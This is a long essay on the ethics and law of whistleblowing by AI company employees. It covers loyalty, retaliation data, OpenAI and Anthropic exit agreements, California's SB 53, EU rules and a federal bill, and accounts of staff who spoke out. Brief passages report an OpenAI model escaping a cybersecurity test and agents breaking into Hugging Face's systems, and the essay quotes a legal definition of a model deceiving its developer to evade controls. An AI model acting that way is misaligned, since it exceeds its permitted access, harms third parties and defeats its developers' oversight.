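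Juan Elegido replied that loyalty to an employer can make sense because it makes an employee more trustworthy, gives her more reason to care about her work, and can make a workplace something like a community. These are good reasons to be loyal to a decent employer, but they do not show that she should help a bad one hide a serious wrong, any more than the benefits of friendship show that she should hide a friend's crimes.

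Duska's argument doesn't free her completely, because a promise of confidentiality binds even people who feel no loyalty. A contractor who dislikes a client may still have promised to keep its designs secret. Her colleagues may also lose their jobs if the company fails. Many of them knew nothing about the wrong, and some may be closer to what Duska meant by friends than the company is. These concerns don't justify hiding a grave danger, but they are a reason to reveal no more than the danger requires.

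Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola come close to reversing the loyalty objection, according to the summary in Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power* (2024). They argue that the roles in an organisation depend on each other, so one person's wrongdoing threatens the working of the whole. On their view, an employee who reports it helps the organisation correct itself, which is part of her job. Jing objects that this account assumes an organisation that is already open and mostly sound, and cannot be expected to work at an intelligence agency that depends on secrecy. The account fits a safety researcher whose managers want to know what she finds. If the executives have decided to mislead the regulator, she can't rely on her role to protect her, though she can fairly say that they are the ones who have betrayed the company.

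### The chance of being wrong

An honest whistleblower can be mistaken. She may have seen one alarming test but missed the three that explained it, or she may not know that colleagues have since fixed the fault. Davis's theory gives her little guidance, because it requires her belief to be true as well as justified. If she is wrong, she never had a duty to speak, though she may have a good excuse for thinking she did.

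The legal scholars Richard Haigh and Peter Bowal rely on conscience instead, and defend whistleblowing as an exercise of the freedom to act on it. Jing objects that society shapes people's consciences, and gives the example of a man who told the church that a woman was practising witchcraft. People at the time could have seen him as a whistleblower. Jing goes too far in concluding that there is no truth outside power for a whistleblower to reveal. The informer did wrong because the woman was not a witch, and the example depends on readers knowing that. But it does show that a sincere and brave person can still do terrible harm to someone innocent, so a whistleblower needs evidence as well as sincerity.

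The risk of error is another reason to tell a regulator rather than a newspaper, since an official can ask the company for the missing tests and close the case if they resolve the concern. A worker can also get advice first, and asking an outsider a carefully worded question reveals much less than publishing a file. In late 2024 Karl Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative launched a service called Third Opinion to help insiders with concerns about AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

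A worker can have a duty to report evidence that falls short of proof, provided she says plainly how strong it is and sends it to someone who can test it. Outsiders usually know less than she does, and Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* describes insiders as the only people able to bring an AI company's internal risks to regulators. If everyone with a justified but uncertain concern waits for certainty before speaking, regulators will hear only from the company.

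### What speaking costs and what it achieves

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

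That figure describes people who exposed large frauds and whose names became known. For *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies. About 22 per cent of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. Many of those who reported had only told a supervisor about a colleague. In the US, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2021) found that 79 per cent of employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. Retaliation itself is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years. These figures are hard to interpret partly because people can count anything from being dismissed to being snubbed as retaliation.

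None of these studies is about AI companies, but they suggest that an AI researcher who raises a concern with her manager runs a moderate risk, while one who becomes publicly known for exposing her employer should expect to lose her job or her standing in it. Money seems to affect how many people accept that risk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, which may explain some of the gap.

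How often speaking works is harder to measure. Every fraud in the 2010 study came to light, so the study cannot show how many employees spoke up and achieved nothing. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which left its clients facing new auditors and closer scrutiny. At many companies, then, people who knew something either kept quiet or failed to get anyone to listen.

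Internal reports may do more good than their lack of publicity suggests. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports to company hotlines in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose staff reported more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The reports may let managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Either way, a worker at a company that takes reports seriously has a good reason to report internally first, as De George advises.

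How much an insider stands to lose affects how much anyone can demand of her. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), people tend to see public whistleblowers as either traitors or heroes, and calling someone a hero implies that she did more than she had to. That implication is often correct. A data labeller with two children and no savings does not have to give up her income for a small chance of correcting a misleading advertisement. But a safety researcher whose own report the company is using to hide a lethal danger has to accept much greater losses, because people are relying on her word. She can sometimes reduce the risk to herself by reporting anonymously. In November 2025, for example, the EU opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its AI law. If speaking in her own name would ruin her and an anonymous report would do nearly as much good, the anonymous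 report is enough to fulfil her duty.

### When the danger is to everyone

In *Whistleblowing*, Charles Foster, a member of the Oxford law faculty, applied these questions to AI staff who believe their employer is putting humanity at risk. He was responding to an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that whistleblower laws usually cover only illegal acts, while the risks that worried them might not involve breaking the law. He considered the reply that an employee has agreed to stay silent in return for the company's money, and that anyone who dislikes this should get the law changed. He asked whether, until the law changes, people should applaud those who break their contracts for reasons of conscience.

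He looked for an answer in the biblical instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's and God what is God's. If AI really does threaten the whole of humanity, he wrote, it is "at least arguable" that a person must blow the whistle even in breach of contract. His argument covers only warning people, so it doesn't support an employee who wants to do bad work or damage code. Someone who does not share his religion can reach the same conclusion through De George's reasoning, since no employer's interest in secrecy could outweigh a warning that would probably save everyone.

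Foster thought breaking the criminal law might be different. His instinct was that Caesar now means the democratic state, so the instruction forbids crimes but not breaches of private agreements. He admitted this was not self-evident, because Parliament writes much of employment law and a chief executive may have more practical power over people than their government does. The escape case is another problem for this distinction. Under the 1850 law, the carter committed a crime as well as breaking his contract, and few people now think the crime was harder to justify than the breach.

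Foster pointed to the sentencing of five Extinction Rebellion activists who had damaged a bank's premises. The judge relied on an earlier judge, Lord Hoffmann, who had said that conscientious lawbreakers in England are expected to keep a sense of proportion, avoid excessive damage and accept the penalty, and that the courts in return consider their motives when sentencing them. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement can meet these expectations by revealing only what is necessary and signing her name. But her employer has promised her nothing in return, and may sue her or cancel her shares however sincere she is. The open letter asked AI companies to promise not to make or enforce agreements that stop staff from raising concerns about risk.

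## What AI companies' contracts forbid and what the law permits

The signers of that letter wanted the companies to give up a power over their staff. The companies' actual power depended on what their agreements contained and which parts a court would enforce.

An AI researcher usually signs several agreements with her employer. When she joins, she signs a confidentiality agreement covering the company's designs, data and unreleased plans, and often agrees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If she receives equity, other documents set the terms for keeping it. When she leaves, the company may offer her a separation agreement, in which she gives up legal claims against it and sometimes promises not to criticise it.

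### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to her summary, quoted in Willison (2024), it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that the ban covered even criticism based on public facts.

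A worker who declines an ordinary severance deal, such as three months' extra pay in return for silence, is no worse off than before the offer, but an OpenAI employee who declined to promise silence could lose vested equity, which was pay for work she had already done. Many philosophers think that a promise extracted by a threat is not binding, and threatening to keep what a person has earned is close to such a threat. OpenAI could have replied that staff accepted the terms of their equity when they joined, but few of them can have expected the company to use those terms to obtain lifelong silence.

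OpenAI soon apologised. It told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released them from their non-disparagement agreements except where the company had made the same promise in return. It also removed the clause from its standard departure papers but kept its ordinary confidentiality terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that these concessions did not change the law, so OpenAI or any other AI company could write similar terms again.

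A second complaint followed in July 2024, when insiders told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that its policy had ever barred such reports, and in October it published a whistleblowing policy. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (late 2025), that policy gives few specific guarantees, and reports go through OpenAI's legal team. An employee who reports an executive would therefore give her evidence to the lawyers who must defend the company against it.

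### Anthropic's severance agreements

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never tied its secret non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who spoke for the company. He said Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. Someone who refused a severance agreement would have lost only the severance.

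A start-up founder who thought critics were too hard on Anthropic said that his two severance templates, from an investor and a law firm, both contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the agreement secret. A company often cannot answer a dismissed worker's complaints without revealing private information about other staff, and it wants to stop the next person who leaves from demanding the same payment. These motives are reasonable, and they make it less likely that Anthropic set out to hide safety problems.

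Secrecy about a non-disparagement agreement misleads people who never signed it. Suppose ten researchers leave an AI company and none of them criticises its safety work. A reader who does not know that six of them promised not to criticise the company will assume that all ten had no complaints, although at most four were free to voice them. A company can disclose that it paid for silence and still keep the amount secret.

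Anthropic dropped these terms in 2024. Its promise not to enforce the old agreements covered only safety concerns, although it released at least one former employee completely. It said it would still honour its own obligations, for example where both sides had promised silence.

At that time staff could also report breaches of Anthropic's safety policy through an anonymous outside platform. Reports went to McCandlish, then the officer responsible for the policy, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, was in charge of them. One employee agreed that contacting her about her brother might be uncomfortable, and said he would suggest adding another board member. Late in 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a whistleblowing policy. Karl Koch, whose AI Whistleblower Initiative had campaigned for this, hoped that Anthropic would also publish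 how many reports staff made and what came of them, which OpenAI had not agreed to do. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust the channel or whether it works.

Both companies' concessions mainly concerned criticism. A former employee may now be free to call her old employer reckless, but her confidentiality agreement still forbids her from publishing the test results that would prove it.

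Some technology companies enforce their contracts against critics. According to Transformer, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. When she appeared on a London stage in late 2025, she stayed silent and gestured to the other speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

### Promises the law will not enforce

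American courts will not enforce a contract term if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. This is the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Judges applying it consider what the parties could fairly expect, how serious any misconduct was, and how closely the term was connected to that misconduct.

In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the owners of an oil well hired a firm to survey it, and the firm promised to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, and the firm told the neighbour. The owners sued for breach, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim because public policy does not allow a contract to conceal a crime. The firm's promise was innocent when it was made and only later came to conceal a wrong, as can happen when a researcher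 signs a non-disclosure agreement in her first week.

A worker cannot be sure how a balancing test will come out until a judge has applied it. Bullock and Arnold think a company might fail to enforce a very broad agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but they say the threat of a lawsuit could keep her quiet even if she would have won.

Fixed rules have replaced the balancing for some kinds of report. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, agreed to pay $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any reward for whistleblowing.

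The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under trade-secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A trade secret is confidential information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and those that don't cannot claim certain extra damages from the worker.

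Suppose an AI company is raising money and tells investors that its new model passed an outside security test. An engineer has the tester's report, which shows that the model failed. Her non-disclosure agreement covers all test results, and she sends the report to the SEC in confidence. The company may not use the agreement to stop or punish her, even though sending the report appears to breach it. The trade-secret immunity applies too, and her contract may mention it, since the Act requires a notice.

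If she sends the same report to a newspaper, she loses both protections. She also risks losing the trade-secret immunity if she includes the design of the company's next model in what she sends the SEC, because the investors' complaint does not depend on that design.

The engineer's promise gives her little moral reason not to make such reports, even though a promise can bind morally when the law will not enforce it. The law already allowed these reports when the company asked for her promise, so the company could never fairly expect the promise to rule them out.

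### Dangerous but lawful

If the company has told investors nothing about the test before it releases the model, and no law required the model to pass, there may be no violation to report. In that case, neither the SEC rule nor the trade-secret immunity protects the engineer, however dangerous she thinks the model is.

Bullock and Arnold describe a harder case. A routine safety test shows that a new model, with a little manipulation by the user, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company, under pressure from competitors, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public, and releases the model. Before California passed its AI law, Bullock and Arnold thought it was highly uncertain whether the company had broken the law, though a prosecutor might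 win a conviction on some charge after a disaster. An employee who reported the problem to a government agency in confidence might have had no legal remedy if the company fired her.

Some laws avoid this gap. American law has long protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Railway workers who report hazardous conditions have similar protection, as do private employees in New York. In California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, the general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of the law or refuse to take part in one, but not those who report or refuse work that is dangerous but lawful.

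A legislature can close the gap by protecting reports of danger, or by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct so that reports of it count as reports of violations. California has done some of both.

### California's fifty people

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started training a very large AI model, using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish information about their models' risks and report serious incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

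Section 1107 of the state's Labor Code, available as Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as murder or extortion if a person did it. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.

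SB 53 forbids a developer from making or enforcing a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that she may report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people in the company with authority over her or authority to investigate. Davis's theory requires that what she reports be true, but SB 53 requires only that she have reasonable cause to believe it.

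California's law protects few whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises it for covering only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model, as well as some cases where nobody is hurt. For example, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, an incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Contractors are not employees, so a data labeller who works through an agency has no protection under these provisions.

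Other employees have some protection under the general statute. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, breaking SB 53 is a violation of California law, so any employee may report it under that statute. Reportable violations include materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids.

Consider again the company whose tests show that its new model is seriously dangerous, and suppose the danger counts as catastrophic. If the executives tell regulators that the tests found nothing, they have probably broken SB 53, and the safety researcher, the capabilities researcher and the office manager may all report them. If the executives instead say nothing misleading and follow their published safety plan, but release the model with safeguards that their staff consider too weak, they may have broken no law. The safety researcher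 can still report the danger because assessing it is her job, but the capabilities researcher probably can't and the office manager certainly can't.

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch think the protections are inadequate as written, but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. For example, officials could accept that an engineer who fixes faults in a model is helping to address the risk of an incident, even if her job title doesn't mention safety.

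The numerical threshold is a separate problem. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that might help someone kill 40 people does not meet that threshold, nor does a chatbot that might contribute to 60 suicides in a year, because each death would be a separate incident. The damage in Bullock and Arnold's example is tens of millions of dollars, so an employee who reported the danger today could not rely on SB 53 unless the attacks on infrastructure could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

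The exact number matters because California doesn't protect workers who report lawful dangers below it. A researcher who expects a lawful project to cause 40 deaths would not be protected for reporting it. SB 53 also requires the risk to be foreseeable and material but sets no minimum probability, so an employee who thinks there is a small chance of a very large disaster cannot tell from the definition whether she is protected.

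California's *SB 53* also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, except with those a report accuses. This is more demanding than a hotline that leads only to the legal department. But a model can go from testing to release in less than three months, so someone needs to be able to pass on an urgent report sooner.

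Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those he considered too onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would replace California's frontier safety rules with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November one of its authors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws. If Congress displaced SB 53's duties on developers, California's general statute would probably survive, but staff would have fewer violations to report under it.

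### What the European Union protects

The European Union relies mainly on the second method, making dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. An employee who shows that her company has ignored such a risk is therefore reporting a breach of the law, and she does not have to estimate how many people might die.

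The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A worker is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believes she needs to reveal the information to expose a breach. She cannot sign these rights away, and she may report to the authorities without telling her employer first.

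The Directive also sometimes protects people who go to the press. A worker may do so if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action by the deadline, which is usually three months. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach properly, for example because they are colluding with the company.

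These rules resemble De George's conditions with the exceptions his critics wanted. They are most useful to people who work under the law of an EU country. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but, if her employer dismisses her in California, she can't count on European law to get her job back.

### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties, would bring the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. It has no minimum number of victims. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress or suitable people in the company about

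- a violation of federal law connected with AI,
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or
- a security lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology.

Under the second item, a worker would need to reasonably believe both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. If she found a dangerous fault and her managers were already fixing it, she would have nothing to report under this item.

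If a company retaliated, the worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if she had no decision after 180 days. She could get her job back, double the pay she had lost, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold think this would clearly solve the problem of broad non-disclosure agreements.

The bill protects only lawful acts, so a worker who broke into a colleague's account to find evidence could not rely on it. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would not cover fears of highly speculative future harms. It offers no rewards, whereas the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, about $5 million each on average. If rewards help explain why employees expose so many health-care frauds, an AI bill that offered rewards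 might bring in more reports, though perhaps also more weak ones.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) apply the standard to the OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. To use SB 53, she would have needed a job that made her a covered employee and reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Under the federal bill, she would have needed only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI was not dealing with it properly.

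Congress had not passed the bill by the beginning of December 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still working on the defence bill on 1 December. If the final defence bill omits the protections and the original bill does not pass separately, the original bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

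| Rule | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| Trade-secret immunity | Anyone | Suspected violations of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| California's general statute | Employees | Violations of law | Officials or suitable people in the company |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53's duties | The attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people in the company |
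| EU Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or officials, and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, neglected dangers and security lapses | Officials, Congress or suitable people in the company |

### How a good channel changes the argument

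A researcher has a weaker case for publishing the company's documents if she can safely report her concern to someone able to act on it, because she can then justify publishing only by the good it would do beyond reporting. The safer and more effective the reporting channel is, the weaker her case for publishing.

Suppose a dangerous release would do 100 units of harm. Publishing the company's files would have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, but would do 20 units of harm by helping competitors and exposing security methods. As before, suppose that publishing is permissible only if its net gain is at least 20 units. If a confidential report to a regulator would have a 45 per cent chance of stopping the release, publishing would add only 5 units of expected benefit and do 20 of harm, so it would clearly be wrong. If the regulator has no technical staff and the report would have only a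 5 per cent chance, publishing would add 45 units, and the net gain of 25 would be enough. On these invented figures, the researcher may publish only if the report's chance of stopping the release is 10 per cent or less.

This treats reporting and publishing as alternatives. When there is time, she should report first and publish only if nobody acts, since a failed report usually does little harm beyond the delay. If the release is tomorrow morning, she may not have time to report first and see whether anyone acts.

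If the researcher uses a channel that is competent but unsafe, the regulator will probably stop the release, but she will probably lose her job. That gives her a better excuse for staying silent, but little reason to go to a newspaper under her own name, which would put her job at even greater risk. She does have a reason to go public if the channel is safe but useless, because she can report without fear but nothing will happen.

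A reporting channel can also be useless because of who runs it. It would have been unreasonable to expect the carter to first take his passengers' case to a commissioner who earned more by sending them back. A company's lawyers are not nearly as bad, and some will take a warning seriously. But a researcher who accuses the chief executive needs to be able to report to someone who doesn't work for him.

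Companies should therefore want good reporting channels in their own interest. Transformer's article is by a journalist with long experience of whistleblowers. He found that nearly all of them had tried an official channel without success before they approached the press. This is one reporter's experience, and people whose internal reports succeed have no reason to call him, but it suggests that a company can prevent some leaks by acting on what its staff tell it. The article also describes an AI company that sent Koch's organisation a cease-and-desist letter after the organisation campaigned among the company's employees for a published whistleblowing policy. If the company's staff later go to a newspaper, it will find it harder to complain that they should have used the proper procedure.

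Gaps in the law also affect whether breaking a contract is justified. A covered employee in California with evidence of a catastrophic risk can go to the attorney general, so she needs a good reason to go to the press instead. A contractor whom the law doesn't cover has a stronger case for disclosing the same evidence outside the company, though she should first consider passing it to a covered colleague, who could report it with legal protection.

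These American channels are of little use to someone who objects to lawful government work. A researcher who believes her company is helping the military build a mass surveillance system may have no violation to report, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. She could write to a member of Congress, but Congress is part of the government that is buying the system. That strengthens her case for telling the public, provided she reveals no more than people need to judge the project. If she can make her argument from facts that are already public, she does not need to break her confidentiality agreement.

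## What AI employees have done and what came of it

Most AI employees who have publicly opposed their employers seem to have avoided breaking a contract. They have refused to sign agreements, resigned, signed open letters or argued inside the company. People who pass on confidential documents usually stay anonymous, so outsiders know much less about them.

### Refusing to promise

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which would have barred him from ever criticising OpenAI again. Refusing broke no promise, but he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth.

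Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested equity within days of Kelsey Piper's report on the exit agreement, and the terms it withdrew were the ones she had described. Publicity almost certainly caused the change, but how much Kokotajlo contributed is less clear. Because he had not signed, he was free to say what refusing had cost him. But Piper had also seen the agreement, so somebody must have shown it to her. If that person had signed it, they broke a promise by showing it to her, because the agreement barred signers from acknowledging that it existed.

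In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that Charles Foster later discussed. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit themselves

1. not to make or enforce agreements against criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by taking away vested pay,
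2. to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation,
3. to let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets, and
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The signers asked companies to tolerate a breach of confidentiality only in their fourth demand. Like De George, they thought staff should first use a good internal channel if one existed.

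The letter came too late to have caused the best-known concessions on its first demand. OpenAI had released its former staff from non-disparagement terms in May, and Anthropic says it began removing such terms on 1 June, three days before the letter appeared. The letter may have had more influence on the law. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, much as the second demand proposed, though legislators were also hearing similar proposals from others. California has not adopted the fourth demand, since SB 53 protects reports to officials but not to the public.

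### Leaving and speaking out

Jan Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within days that they would accept later release dates if a model did not yet meet their safety standard. But Leike's team had disbanded, OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company, and Leike did not get the larger investment in safety that he had wanted.

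Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers who spoke carefully to the press expressed fear in private.

Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left the AI industry altogether after four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still had shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he thought a company under pressure to race would have to. According to The Next Web's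 *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies was real but inadequate, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Coxon does not seem to have broken any agreement. Anthropic had stopped using non-disparagement terms as standard two years earlier, and published accounts of his warning mention no documents or technical secrets. Some colleagues may have resented that he described what they said in private, even though he named no one. AI executives had already said publicly that their technology might cause human extinction, so although news reports called Coxon a whistleblower, he was not exposing a hidden wrong. He added evidence that the executives meant what they said.

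Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), a second current employee confirmed some of what Coxon had said. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, though the employees could still be wrong about the danger.

Within a day or so, people had viewed the post more than 115 million times. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so Coxon probably had more effect on the timing than on the senator's opinion. On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, as did Kokotajlo and a former Google DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner.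 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Coxon's resignation clearly led to his invitation, but the hearing may not lead to a law.

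### Asking the government to slow their employers down

Staff who sign a public letter while still employed put more strain on their promise of loyalty. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the employees wanted an international effort to slow the technology down so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that she was one of 1,386 signers, and she guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading companies.

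The signers asked the government to restrain their own employers. Even someone who believes strictly in keeping one's word could accept this, because the signers acted openly and could keep doing their jobs properly while they waited for an answer.

In September, soon after Coxon resigned, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. They used the letter's word, which suggests the signers at least helped make the idea familiar. But the executives might well have said the same thing without the letter, because several other things had happened since the spring. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can work on a task for long periods without supervision, broke into Hugging Face. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, published its investigation of the attack. Coxon said the report shocked him, and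 he resigned days later.

Their endorsement also did not amount to a slowdown, which Coxon was still asking for in October. The companies' dealings with outside evaluators changed more concretely. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees, although its employees were not to share model designs with them. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Altman had promised to expand outside evaluation in response to that summer's safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both the staff who raised those concerns and the people who investigated the attack can claim part of the credit.

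### A campaign inside Google DeepMind

Alex Turner went further than signing a letter, and says in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he began campaigning in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers had shot two people dead. When he learned that Google sold services used by the department's agencies, he emailed the chief executives of Google, Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, but none of them replied. In February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to allow the military "all lawful use" of its models. Turner then tried to stop Google from accepting the same terms, which he feared would permit autonomous weapons and mass profiling by AI.

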